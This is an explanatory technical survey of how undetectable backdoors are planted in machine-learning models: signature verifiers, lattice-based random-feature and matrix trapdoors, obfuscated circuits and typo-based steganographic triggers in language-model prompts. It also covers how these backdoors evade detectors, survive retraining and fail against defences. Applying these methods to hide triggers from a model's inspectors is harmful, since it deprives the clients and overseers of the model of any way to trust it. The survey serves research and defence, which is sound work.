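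The inspector cannot activate the backdoor with this, but he can disable it by forcing the verifier's output to "reject", which restores h on every input. He can also run Verify on the bank's past applications. Any that pass were made by someone with the signing key, and they give the bank a demonstration of the backdoor that the inspector cannot produce himself.

By contrast, the decryption network that Goldwasser and colleagues cite reveals its secret key. The network comes from Klivans and Sherstov's *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*. Goldwasser and colleagues credit it correctly in their reference list, but their text names Klivans and Servedio. Klivans and Sherstov wanted to prove that certain simple functions are hard to learn from examples. Anyone with a public key can encrypt random bits, and so produce any number of ciphertexts labelled with the right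 plaintext. An algorithm that learned to predict the labels would break the encryption. So if the encryption is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn a family of functions that includes the decryption function.

In one of the encryption schemes they use, due to Oded Regev, the private key is a list s of numbers modulo a prime p. A ciphertext is a list a and a number b. It decrypts to 0 if b minus the sum of the products a_j s_j is closer to 0 than to p/2, modulo p, and to 1 otherwise. For example, if p = 17, s = (3, 5) and a = (2, 4), the sum is 6 + 20 = 26. If b = 10, the difference is −16, or 1 modulo 17, so the plaintext is 0. If b = 1, the difference is −25, or 9 modulo 17, so the plaintext is 1.

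Klivans and Sherstov compute this by comparing a weighted sum of the ciphertext's bits with a series of intervals. They start with an AND of perceptrons, which cannot compute it from the bits alone, so they add the products of pairs of bits as inputs. Two layers are then enough. The weights depend on s, and anyone who can read them can recover s by simple arithmetic.

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. Kalavasis and colleagues later achieved both properties by combining signatures with obfuscation, but their honest procedure also includes obfuscation.

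### A verifier four layers deep

Ordinary signature verification is a long computation, and turning it into a network step by step could make the network conspicuously deep. To avoid this, the signer can add a transcript of the whole verification to the signature, including every intermediate bit. The network then checks all the steps at once, each involving only a few bits, and takes the AND of the results. This needs only a constant number of layers, whatever the signature scheme, but it makes the trigger longer. If verification takes a million elementary steps, the transcript adds about a million bits to the original 512-bit signature, and the input must have room for them all.

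Goldwasser and colleagues also give a more economical verifier, based on a lattice signature scheme by Cash, Hofheinz, Kiltz and Peikert. Here the message m and the signature σ are both strings of bits. The verification key contains matrices A_i and numbers y_i, and a signature is valid if

m · A_i · σ = y_i (mod q)

for every i. For a fixed message these are linear equations in σ, which would be easy to solve if σ could contain any numbers. Requiring every entry to be 0 or 1 makes the problem hard. The signing key is a special basis of a related lattice, with which the signer can find such solutions. A forger cannot even come close: for some constant α below 1/2, it is infeasible to find m and σ that satisfy every equation to within αq.

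The network has four layers:

1. Perceptrons compute the product of each message bit with each signature bit.
2. For each equation, a unit forms the weighted sum of these products, subtracts y_i to get a number z, and outputs sin(πz/q).
3. Perceptrons check that each sine is close to zero.
4. A final perceptron takes the AND.

The sine tests whether an equation holds modulo q, because sin(πz/q) is zero exactly when z is a multiple of q. Suppose q = 8, the message is (1, 0), and one equation requires 2m₁σ₁ + m₁σ₂ + 4m₂σ₂ to equal 3. The signature (1, 1) gives 3, so z = 0 and the sine is 0. The signature (1, 0) gives 2, so z = −1 and the sine is about −0.38. With a tolerance of 0.2, this signature would be rejected.

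Adding this verifier to a network of depth d gives a network of depth d or 4, whichever is larger. But the first layer would need a million units for a message and a signature of 1,000 bits each. Goldwasser and colleagues say networks with this verifier look more like naturally trained ones than a network that runs an arbitrary verification procedure does, but they could not turn this into a proof of undetectability. A client who had ordered a standard image classifier would also have reason to be suspicious of the sine units.

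The network also accepts inputs that the signature scheme does not. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers make cryptographic primitives for digital computers, which work on bits, while neural networks work on real numbers. In the four-layer verifier, a first-layer unit outputs 1 when its message input and its signature input add up to at least 2. If someone submits the message (1.5, 1) and the signature (0.5, 1), the four sums are 2, 2.5, 1.5 and 2, so the units output 1, 1, 0, 1. No binary message and signature produce those outputs. An attacker who can submit fractions can therefore create patterns that the scheme's security proof does not cover. A trainer who anticipates this can close the gap by rounding the inputs first, which adds another layer.

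### Gradient descent and what it leaves in place

A bank that suspected nothing might still adjust the model, for instance by training it further on its newest applications. Training usually uses gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (a measure of the model's errors) and moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive this. The bank's data contain no valid signatures, so the verifier always outputs "reject", and small changes to its weights don't affect any answer. The gradients for those weights are therefore zero, and training leaves them unchanged while it updates the rest of the network.

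Goldwasser and colleagues generalise this. They call a network persistent with respect to a loss if the loss has zero gradient at the current weights, and they prove that any network can be converted into a persistent one that computes the same function, has one more layer and is only a constant factor larger. The proof places three copies of the network side by side and adds a perceptron that outputs 1 if at least two of the copies do. Changing a single weight in one copy doesn't affect the output, because the other two copies still form a majority. The perceptron's own weights can also change slightly without affecting the output. For example, its threshold is 3/2, but any value between 0 and 3 gives the same result. Every partial derivative is therefore zero, and gradient descent never changes the weights.

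The theorem is weaker than it sounds because its proof concerns networks of perceptrons, whose outputs jump between 0 and 1. A small change to a weight almost never causes a jump, so the gradients of such networks are zero nearly everywhere, even without the copies. Practitioners therefore train networks with smoother units and take gradients of the score before the final decision. The theorem would no longer cover a client who did the same here by adding up the three copies' scores instead of their votes.

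A fully persistent network is also easy to recognise. If the bank runs one step of training and no weight changes, it knows that the network did not come from an ordinary training run. The verifier on its own is harder to notice, because only its weights stay fixed.

The theorem applies to any loss that depends on the weights only through the network's answers. It doesn't cover weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks weights directly, regardless of the data. If weight decay shrinks the weights of an AND gate from 1 to 0.99 and leaves the threshold at 2, the gate can never output 1 again. Setting the threshold at 1.5 leaves a margin, but enough decay would eliminate it. The theorem also doesn't cover changes to many weights at once, such as adding random noise to all of them, because these can alter two or three copies together.

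Pruning deletes units that seem to contribute nothing. The verifier's last unit outputs 0 on all the bank's data, which protects the verifier from gradient descent but makes the unit an obvious candidate for pruning. Deleting it disables the backdoor.

Retraining from scratch removes the verifier along with the rest of the model. Distillation, in which the client trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers, also removes a separate verifier, as Ngo and colleagues acknowledge. This follows from the proof of black-box undetectability. Distillation is an efficient procedure that only queries the model, so except with negligible probability, none of its queries contains a valid signature. The old model then answers every query exactly as h would, and the client gets the same new model as if it had distilled h. However, the client needs enough computing power to train the new model, and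 may have hired Snoogle because it lacked that power.

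## Backdoors hidden in the random numbers used for training

Someone who reads the weights can find the signature backdoor because the trainer has added a circuit to the network. In the white-box constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer adds nothing to the network. She uses the architecture, training algorithm and data that the client specified, and cheats only in choosing the random numbers for the first layer. If the client demanded a cryptographic proof that the trainer had run the right program on the right data, she could give one. To rule out the backdoor, the client would have to supply the random numbers himself or otherwise make sure they were generated honestly. Anyone who controlled the trainer's random number generator could presumably plant the same backdoor without her knowledge.

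### Random Fourier features

The first construction targets a training method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer. For an input x, hidden unit i computes the feature

φ_i(x) = cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)),

where ⟨g_i, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The trainer draws every coordinate of g_i from the standard normal distribution and the shift b_i uniformly between 0 and 1. She then leaves them fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights w_i, and the finished classifier is

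h(x) = sgn(Σ w_i φ_i(x)),

where sgn gives the sign of the sum, +1 or −1.

Each feature is a wave across the space of inputs, and g_i sets its direction and wavelength. A single wave is little use for judging a loan application, but a weighted sum of many waves can approximate a complicated boundary between good and bad loans. With enough features, the method does about as well as a kernel method, which classifies a new input by its similarity to the training examples. It also takes little computation, because finding the output weights is a linear problem.

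### Continuous Learning With Errors

The trainer needs vectors g_i that look random but have a hidden property that she can use. She gets them from Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), a problem that Goldwasser and colleagues take from a 2021 paper by Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang. Fix a secret vector s of length 1 in d dimensions. A sample is a pair (y, z), where y consists of d standard normal numbers and

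z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1).

Here γ is a fixed scale, e is small Gaussian noise, and "mod 1" means taking the fractional part. The problem is to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which z is uniformly random and independent of y.

For example, if s = (0.6, 0.8), γ = 10 and y = (0.5, −1.2), the inner product of s and y is 0.30 − 0.96 = −0.66. Multiplying by 10 gives −6.6, which is 0.4 modulo 1. With noise of 0.01, z is 0.41. Someone who knows s can predict z from y to within the noise, but in high dimensions z looks like a random number between 0 and 1 to anyone else.

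The trainer's version drops z and keeps only vectors y for which z is close to 1/2, so γ⟨y, s⟩ is always close to a half-integer such as −6.5 or 7.5. Cryptographers call the resulting distribution "Gaussian pancakes", because the vectors lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to s, spaced 1/γ apart. For d = 100, the hardness theorem requires γ to be at least 2√d = 20. At γ = 20 the spacing is 0.05, so a plot of the vectors' positions along s would show about 80 layers between −2 and 2, the range that contains about 95 per cent of standard normal numbers. Along almost any other direction the plot would show an ordinary bell curve, and there are far too many directions to try them all.

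### Flipping every feature at once

The trainer uses these vectors as the g_i of the network and keeps k = γs as the backdoor key. To activate the backdoor, she adds k to the input. Since ⟨g_i, k⟩ is close to j + 1/2 for some integer j, each feature becomes

cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i) + 2π(j + 1/2)) = −cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)),

up to a small error. The extra angle is a whole number of turns plus half a turn, and half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine. Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, whatever output weights the training produced.

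With the vector s and scale γ from the example above, the key is (6, 8). Suppose the network has two features with g₁ = (0.45, −0.4), g₂ = (1.05, 0.15) and no shifts. Their inner products with the key are −0.5 and 7.5. For the input (0.2, 0.1), the features are cos(18°) = 0.951 and cos(81°) = 0.156. Adding the key gives the input (6.2, 8.1), for which the features are −0.951 and −0.156. With output weights of 0.6 and −0.8, this changes the score from 0.45 to −0.45.

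The noise in the half-integers matters only for inputs whose score is already very close to zero. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training leaves every input a small margin. Without that assumption, they suggest that the key holder use standard methods for finding adversarial examples on the few inputs near the boundary.

Adding the key twice restores the original answer, because two half-turns make a full turn. The lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use a variant of the distribution in which the inner products with the key are whole numbers. In this variant, adding the key leaves every feature unchanged, so two very different inputs get the same answer. The notes call this the dual of the usual goal, which is to make two similar inputs get different answers.

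The key can be limited to a small part of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues pick d of the D coordinates at random, plant the layered pattern in those coordinates of each g_i, and fill the rest with ordinary samples from a normal distribution. With a million inputs and d = 100, the key changes 100 coordinates by about 2 each, so its length is 20. The theorem lets d be any fixed root of D, such as the cube root in this example. However, the hidden pattern then has only 100 dimensions, which makes the lattice problem that protects it easier.

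### Why a detector would solve a lattice problem

If a tester could tell backdoored networks from honest ones, it could also be used to tell layered vectors from normal ones. Someone with a batch of vectors of either kind could use them as the first layer of a network, train the output weights on any data, and give the network to the tester. The training code is the same in both cases, so normal vectors produce an honest network and layered vectors produce a backdoored one.

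According to Goldwasser and colleagues, Bruna and her co-authors showed that anyone who could distinguish CLWE samples from random ones could also find approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, including the hardest ones. A lattice consists of all whole-number combinations of a set of basis vectors. In two dimensions, one can find the shortest non-zero combination on graph paper, but in hundreds of dimensions nobody knows an efficient way to find one nearly as short. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the difficulty of the same kind of problem.

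The theorem also explains why spectral methods, a popular family of backdoor detectors, fail. They look for directions in which a set of vectors varies more than it should, but the layers are so closely spaced that the vectors' variance along s is practically 1, as it is in every other direction. As further evidence that the pattern is hard to detect, earlier papers proved that algorithms that learn only averages over the samples need more than polynomially many queries to solve problems closely related to CLWE. A polynomial number of samples does contain enough information to reveal the pattern, so a tester with unlimited time could find it by trying directions until the layers appeared.

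### What the key adds

An undetectable key isn't necessarily useful. Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength as the ratio between the best result an efficient outsider can achieve and what the key holder can achieve. For a backdoor that flips answers, a natural measure is the length of the change an outsider needs divided by the length of the key. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation that the 2022 lattice-based backdoor has a strength below one, meaning an outsider can do better than the key holder, but they don't give a proof.

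A rough calculation makes it plausible that an outsider could flip the classifier's answer without the key. For two inputs a distance r apart, the correlation between their random features is e^(−2π²r²), which is 0.82 at a distance of 0.1 and less than 0.01 at a distance of 0.5. The classifier can therefore generalise only between inputs a few tenths apart, and a trainer has to scale the data accordingly. The key is much longer than this, at least 2√d, or 20 when d = 100. An outsider who moves an input by a distance of only 1 in a random direction gets features almost unrelated to the old ones, so the answer should flip about half the time, and a few attempts would usually be enough.

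The same calculation suggests that the triggered input would look odd. If the data are scaled so that the classifier works, a step of length 20 takes the input far from anything in the training set. The proof of undetectability covers only the model, not the triggered inputs.

The backdoor is also replicable, since the key holder adds the same vector to every input. If one of Snoogle's customers leaked that vector, others could use the backdoor without Snoogle.

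### A version for ReLU networks

The second construction from 2022 works the same way but hides a different pattern. Its features are ReLU(⟨g_i, x⟩), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network averages the features and outputs yes if the result exceeds a threshold. An honest trainer again draws the g_i from the normal distribution. The dishonest trainer gives them slightly more variance in a secret direction ν that has only a few nonzero coordinates. Detecting such a direction is called sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA).

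To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds λν, a multiple of the secret direction ν, to the input. The average of ReLU over a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), so a larger spread raises the average. For an input of length 1, σ is 1 and the average is about 0.40. If the secret direction has a variance of 2 instead of 1, and λ is 2, a typical triggered input has σ = √(1 + 4 × 2) = 3 and an average of about 1.20. The higher average changes a no to a yes, but the trigger cannot change a yes to a no.

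Undetectability here depends on the planted clique conjecture. Suppose coin tosses decide which pairs among n people are friends, and someone then secretly picks a group much smaller than √n and makes all its members friends with each other. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can detect this change. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a proof that a sparse-PCA detector could be used to detect it.

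They did not try to optimise the construction, and it is a weak threat. Anyone can raise the average in an honest network of this kind by making the input longer. Tripling an input of length 1 gives σ = 3 with a change of length 2, as in the example with the key. The equal-weight network also hardly works as a classifier, because with many features the average depends almost entirely on the input's length. Like the cosine version, the backdoor is replicable.

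### Distant inputs with nearly equal outputs

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's construction, published at ICML 2026, also changes only the random first layer. However, it works in deep networks, the key provably gives an advantage, and even a tester with unlimited time can barely detect it. In return, the key holder gets a different power, the ability to change an input substantially while keeping the output almost the same.

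The first layer multiplies the input, which has n coordinates, by a matrix A with m rows, where m is much smaller than n. An honest trainer fills A with independent standard normal numbers. Such a matrix compresses the input while roughly preserving the distances between data points, a fact known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, so it is a natural first step in a network. The dishonest trainer chooses A together with a secret vector z, all of whose entries are +1 or −1, so that Az is extremely close to zero. For any input x,

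A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

The later layers receive almost the same numbers for x and x + z, and so produce almost the same output.

If the matrix has a single row, finding z means dividing n numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums. For three random numbers there may be no good division, but for a hundred there are 2^100 possible divisions, and some of them give extremely close sums. Finding one of the best divisions is hard. With m rows, the same division has to balance every row.

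The trainer avoids the search by picking z first. For each row, she draws a tiny target b and an ordinary random row g, then adds (b − ⟨g, z⟩)/n times z to g. Suppose n = 4, z = (1, −1, −1, 1), g = (0.9, −0.3, 0.5, 1.2) and b = 0.02. The inner product of g and z is 1.9, so she adds −0.47 times z and gets (0.43, 0.17, 0.97, 0.73), whose inner product with z is 0.02. With a million coordinates, the correction to each weight is only about 0.001.

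Snoogle could use this backdoor to change every number in an approved application by one unit with hardly any effect on the score, but not to turn a refusal into an approval. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that attackers could use such pairs of inputs to create false positives or false negatives in sensitive systems. The key holder can only change an input along one fixed pattern, and they leave open whether a trainer can plant more flexible control. As in the 2022 constructions, an observer can learn the key from one pair of inputs. The trainer can also use z to prove that she made the model.

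### Counting the hidden solutions

The matrix this procedure produces is not exactly normal. For a bound κ, let N(A) be the number of solutions for A, meaning sign vectors z for which every entry of Az is at most κ√n in absolute value. Because the trainer picks z first and then a matrix to fit it, matrices with more solutions are more likely to come up. The density of the backdoored distribution at A is the honest density multiplied by N(A), up to a constant, so the two distributions would be identical if every matrix had the same number of solutions.

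The average of N(A) is about 2^n(0.8κ)^m, because there are 2^n sign vectors and, for small κ, each one satisfies a given row with a probability of about 0.8κ. This average reaches 1 at a threshold of about κ = 1.25 × 2^(−n/m). If the trainer makes κ much smaller than that, an honest matrix will rarely have any solution, so a tester with unlimited time can recognise the backdoor by finding one. At that threshold, Az is smaller by a factor of about 2^(n/m) than it would be for a random sign vector.

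The central part of the proof shows that N(A) is usually close to its average. Take two random sign vectors x and y, and let ρ be the share of coordinates in which they agree minus the share in which they differ. If both vectors were independent as far as A is concerned, the chance that both satisfied a row would be the product of the separate chances. The overlap raises it by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − ρ²). Over m rows, this comes to about 1 + mρ²/2. Since ρ² is 1/n on average,

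E[N²]/E[N]² ≈ 1 + m/(2n).

A ratio close to 1 means that N(A) is rarely far from its average. The full proof also handles pairs that overlap heavily, which adds a logarithmic factor. Standard inequalities then bound the total variation distance between backdoored and honest matrices by about √(m/n), up to logarithms and constants.

Older cryptographic functions with similar trapdoors do not have this difficulty because they use modular arithmetic, whose symmetries keep the number of solutions the same, or nearly the same, for every instance. In ordinary arithmetic, similar inputs have similar outputs, so the number of solutions fluctuates between instances. Bogdanov and colleagues found, to their surprise, that most of this fluctuation comes from the enormous number of pairs of sign vectors that are almost unrelated, even though each pair contributes very little.

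The bound is close to the best possible, because a tester who knows nothing about z can almost reach it by summing the squared weights. Forcing a row's inner product with z to be nearly zero removes one of the row's n degrees of freedom, so the sum over all m rows is smaller by m on average. For an honestly sampled matrix, the sum has mean mn and standard deviation √(2mn), so the shift is √(m/(2n)) standard deviations.

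### Three constraints and a theorem

The theorem applies to networks that satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer is a compressing matrix of normal random numbers that stays fixed during training.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they neither stretch nor shrink any distance by more than certain factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

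All three help protect the key from outsiders. If inputs could be arbitrary real numbers, anyone could find an exact collision with basic algebra, because m linear equations in more than m unknowns always have a non-zero solution. Requiring whole numbers of limited size turns this into a hard lattice problem. The second constraint ensures that any two inputs with nearly equal outputs also had nearly equal values after the first layer. Subtracting one input from the other then gives a whole-number vector v with Av close to zero, and finding such vectors efficiently would break Learning With Errors, a standard lattice assumption.

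The lattice assumption concerns honest matrices, but A is backdoored, so the proof must also relate an outsider's chances of success on the two kinds of matrix. A total variation distance of 0.03, for example, would not rule out an outsider who succeeded 3 per cent of the time on backdoored matrices and never on honest ones. The proof therefore uses a stricter measure, the Rényi divergence, which equals the logarithm of the ratio E[N²]/E[N]² above. With this measure, the proof shows that an outsider who succeeds with probability p on backdoored matrices succeeds with probability at least about p² on honest ones, so if the probability of success on honest matrices is negligible, it is also negligible on backdoored ones.

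For this kind of backdoor, the definition of strength uses two distances. The key holder can always make the outputs for x and x + z agree to within δ₀. No efficient outsider, even with all the weights, can find any two distinct inputs whose outputs agree to within δ₁, except with negligible probability. The strength is δ₁/δ₀, and the backdoor is meaningful only if this exceeds 1. The theorem says that it is at least of the order of

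2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion),

leaving out a small power of m. The distortion is the later layers' largest stretching factor divided by their smallest.

### The clothing images

Bogdanov and colleagues trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. The network's fixed first layer is a 256 × 784 matrix. An ordinary classifier would violate the second constraint, because its last layer would have to compress the data to ten classes. The network instead produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture, and a separate linear classifier identifies the type of clothing from it. Together, they classified about 89 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with at most about 84 per cent for purely linear models.

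A change of one unit per pixel would be invisible, so they added a scaled-up version of z. To keep the altered pixels within range, they first made all the pictures greyer, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5 per cent. In their example, the network places a visibly altered picture of an ankle boot much closer to the original than it places a picture of another ankle boot. This shows that a network can satisfy the three constraints and still learn something useful. They describe this as a proof of concept and leave the analysis of total variation distance at this size for future work. Other groups have planted related backdoors in more practical image classifiers, under different assumptions.

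The formulas suggest that the theorem guarantees little for a network this small:

| | n = 784, m = 256 | n = 1,000,000, m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| √(m/n) | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 2^(n/m) | about 8 | about 10^301 |
| 2^(n/m)/√(nm) | 0.02 | about 3 × 10^296 |
| Advantage of the sum-of-squares test | 0.16 | 0.009 |

A distance of 0.57 would let the best possible tester guess correctly almost 80 per cent of the time, though the theorem's unknown constants could make the true figure higher or lower. The sum-of-squares test alone would be right about 58 per cent of the time. The formula gives a strength below 1 even before dividing by the distortion. Each layer of the network's leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by 0.01, can increase the distortion by a factor of 100.

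The theorem gives a much stronger result with a million inputs and a first layer of a thousand units. The simple test would require pooling roughly 13,000 models to tell an honest supplier from a dishonest one. Even 31 layers of leaky ReLU units would reduce the strength by only a factor of 10^62.

But networks commonly store weights as 32-bit numbers, which are too imprecise for a backdoor this strong. To make Az as small as the theorem promises, the trainer needs weights with about 1,000 binary digits each, which the proof allows by assuming that precision can grow with n. Rounding the weights to 32 bits adds an error of about 0.000025 to each entry of Az. This is still about 40,000 times smaller than the effect of changing a single input coordinate by one, so the key would remain useful. However, the number format would limit its strength to far less than 10^296.

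### Searching for collisions

In a second experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues tested how well an outsider could attack a single layer with n = 100 inputs. They planted an all-ones vector z and had each algorithm search for vectors with entries −1, 0 and 1. This choice of z made no difference to the algorithms they tried. One algorithm picked the shortest column of A. Two more elaborate ones, from an earlier paper that all three authors wrote with Vaikuntanathan, each kept the best of 100 attempts. The table gives the size of Az for the planted vector and for the best vector any of the three algorithms found.

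| m | Planted | Best found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^(−10) | 0.03 | 1.9 × 10^8 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10^(−10) | 0.09 | 3.5 × 10^8 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10^(−10) | 0.13 | 3.9 × 10^8 |

Bogdanov and colleagues round the strength up slightly, to about 10^9. More importantly, they planted solutions far smaller than the statistical theorem allows. The printed sizes appear to be in units of √n, which puts κ at about 10^(−10), whereas the theorem needs κ to be around 0.001 for m = 10. An honestly generated matrix would contain a solution as good as the planted one with a probability of about 10^(−71), so anyone who found z would know that the trainer had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues concede that backdoors this strong are no longer statistically undetectable. They suggest, without proof, that the backdoors may still be computationally undetectable.

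The results would have been very different if the trainer had stayed within the theorem's range, with κ at 1.25 × 2^(−n/m). The planted vector would have a size of about 0.002 for m = 10, 0.10 for m = 20 and 0.39 for m = 30. It would beat the best algorithm by a factor of about 14 in the first case, roughly tie in the second and lose in the third. At this size, a trainer can hardly make a backdoor both strong and statistically hidden.

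The evidence for computational hiding is thin. Bogdanov and colleagues also tried LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, on matrices with up to 50 columns. With n = (10/3)m, it failed to find the planted vector whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3). They expect rounding errors to defeat it on larger matrices, but cryptanalysts can run LLL with more precise arithmetic or use stronger algorithms. For m = 30, the planted vector in the lattice that LLL searches has a length of about 10, while the shortest unrelated vectors have a length of about 2,400 by a standard estimate. A gap that wide often makes a planted vector easy to find.

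They also applied a standard statistical test to the rows of a backdoored matrix and found no sign of departure from a normal distribution. That test measures only whether a row's values are lopsided or have unusually heavy or light tails, not whether their mean is unusual. Because the planted z consisted of ones, the numbers in every row added up to almost exactly zero, so summing a row would have revealed the backdoor. A random z would defeat that check, but the experiment shows that passing one test can be weak evidence that a matrix has no backdoor.

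## Obfuscated circuits and hashed triggers in language models

The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues need a network with a random first layer. Kalavasis and colleagues remove that restriction by applying an obfuscator to the whole model. An obfuscator is a compiler that turns a program into one with the same behaviour but unintelligible code. With it, a trainer can attach a secret branch to any network and hide it even from someone who reads every weight. How much an obfuscator can hide depends on how "unintelligible" is defined.

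### Why ideal obfuscation is impossible

Ideally, the obfuscated program would be a "virtual black box". Someone who held its code could compute nothing that she couldn't also compute by submitting inputs and looking at the answers. Formally, for every efficient algorithm A that reads the obfuscated program O(P), there would be an efficient algorithm S that can only query P, with

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| ≤ negl(n),

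where n is the length of P. With such an obfuscator, white-box access would be worth no more than query access. Snoogle could obfuscate a model with a signature backdoor, and the proof against queries would cover readers of the weights as well.

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) proved that no compiler can do this for all programs. They first published the result in 2001. Their counterexample uses two random k-bit strings, α and β. Program C outputs β on the input α and zeros on every other input. Program D takes a program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

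Someone who holds the code of both programs, however scrambled, can run D on C and get 1. If she has Z, a program that always outputs zeros, in place of C, she gets 0, except in the unlikely case that β is all zeros. She can therefore tell C from Z by running D once. With queries alone, she would have to guess α or submit to D a program that happens to output β on α. For k = 128, a billion billion queries would give her about a 3 in 10^21 chance of success. Having the code helps because she can give it to another program as input, which she can't do with a box that only answers queries.

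Barak and colleagues combine C and D into a single program by adding an input bit that selects between them. The construction is harder for circuits because a circuit has a fixed input length, and its obfuscated description may be too long to fit in that input. They use pseudorandom functions to solve this problem.

Barak and colleagues concede that their counterexample is somewhat contrived and leave open whether some useful class of programs can be obfuscated. But they also construct signature schemes that meet the usual security definition even though anyone can extract the signing key from any program that signs. A backdoored model contains only the verification program, so this particular result doesn't threaten Snoogle.

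### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) gives a weaker guarantee. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, one program might compute (a + b)(a − b) and another a² − b², padded to the same length. After obfuscation, a reader can't feasibly tell which formula the programmer used. The counterexample above doesn't apply to iO, because C and Z give different outputs on α.

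Given unlimited time, a compiler can achieve this kind of obfuscation by searching through all programs in alphabetical order and outputting the first one that behaves like the original. Two originals with the same behaviour therefore compile to the same program. Doing this efficiently is hard. Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2021) note in *Spoofing Generalization* that researchers have shown some proposed methods to fail, and that a more recent one by Jain, Lin and Sahai works if four cryptographic assumptions hold.

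iO's guarantee is stronger than it looks, because iO hides whatever any other obfuscator could hide. Suppose another obfuscator O hides a secret about a program P. Then iO(O(P)) hides it too, because anyone with O(P) could apply iO to it themselves. Since O(P) behaves exactly like P, iO(O(P)) is indistinguishable from iO(P), provided P is first padded to the same length as O(P). So iO(P) also hides the secret.

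Even so, iO doesn't by itself hide a signature backdoor. Its definition covers only equivalent programs, and the clean and backdoored models give different answers on applications that carry a valid signature, even though nobody without the signing key can find such an application. Cryptographers have defined a stronger notion, differing-inputs obfuscation, for programs where it is infeasible to find an input on which they differ, but there are reasons to doubt that it is possible for all programs.

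### A branch that only a seed can open

Kalavasis and colleagues get around this with a pseudorandom generator, PRG, that stretches a seed of λ bits into 2λ bits. The trainer picks a random seed s and computes r = PRG(s). She also generates a signing key and a verification key vk. If C is the original model as a circuit, and the input consists of three parts, (w, u, σ), the backdoored circuit outputs

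Ĉ(w) if PRG(u) = r and Verify(vk, w, σ) accepts,

C(w) otherwise.

Ĉ is the behavior the trainer wants from the model when the backdoor is active. In the bank's case, Ĉ always approves the loan. The trainer obfuscates the circuit. To trigger the backdoor, she writes s into the u positions and her signature on w into the σ positions.

The proof uses an imaginary third circuit, which has the same branch but a truly random string in place of r. With λ = 128, the generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, so a random string has a seed with probability at most 2^(−128). If it has no seed, no input can open the branch, so the third circuit behaves like the honest one on every input, and iO makes the two indistinguishable. The third circuit differs from the backdoored one only in the string r, so anyone who could tell those two apart could also tell the generator's output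 from random bits. Therefore, no efficient tester can distinguish the honest model from the backdoored one.

The trainer uses a pseudorandom generator because she needs puzzles that are hard when she draws them at random. Kalavasis and colleagues explain why she can't instead use a logical formula that only she knows how to satisfy. The usual hardness conjecture for formulas is only that no efficient algorithm solves all of them. For any fixed formula with a solution, a trivial algorithm can have the solution written into it.

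The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable. Without it, the seed would work as a password that any customer could pass on. Kalavasis and colleagues say that non-replicability also requires the obfuscation, because an inspector could otherwise read the secret key. This seems mistaken, since the circuit contains only the verification key.

The proof also omits a step. The definition of iO covers only circuits of equal size, so an honest supplier would have to pad her circuit to the size of one containing a generator check, a signature verifier and Ĉ. Otherwise, a tester might recognise the backdoored model by its length.

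### From network to circuit and back

These obfuscators work on Boolean circuits, so the honest supplier converts the trained network to a circuit, obfuscates it and converts the result back into a network of ReLU units. The dishonest supplier does the same but adds the branch before obfuscating.

Converting back is awkward because the output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its input, but reading a binary digit requires a jump. For an input with n coordinates, Kalavasis and colleagues have the network process 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies. Some copies may fall too close to a jump and give a meaningless result, but at least n + 2 copies are read correctly. The network outputs the median of the results, which must lie within the range of the correct ones.

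The trigger goes into the last binary digits of each input number. Suppose an application consists of 100 numbers between 0 and 1. If the first 16 binary digits of each hold the real content and the next seven are free, there are 700 bits of room, enough for a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature, and each number changes by less than 1/65,536. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that a client who added a little noise to every input would destroy the trigger. They expect that modified attacks could survive such fixes, but they don't construct any.

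### Prompts that carry a code

Because a language model's prompt has no last digits to alter, Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the trainer has a steganographic function, which hides a secret code in ordinary text. It takes a prompt t and a code m and returns an altered prompt t′, from which a second function recovers m. The backdoored model decodes every prompt it receives. If the result is a seed of r, the model passes the prompt to a second, malicious language model. Otherwise, it answers normally. The theorem for language models therefore assumes that one-way functions, efficient iO and such a steganographic function exist.

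Their example of such a function uses typos, with a correctly spelled word standing for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A random 128-bit seed contains about 64 ones, so the prompt would need at least 128 suitable words and about 64 spelling mistakes. As a defence, Kalavasis and colleagues mention having another language model correct typos before passing the prompt on, which would erase the code.

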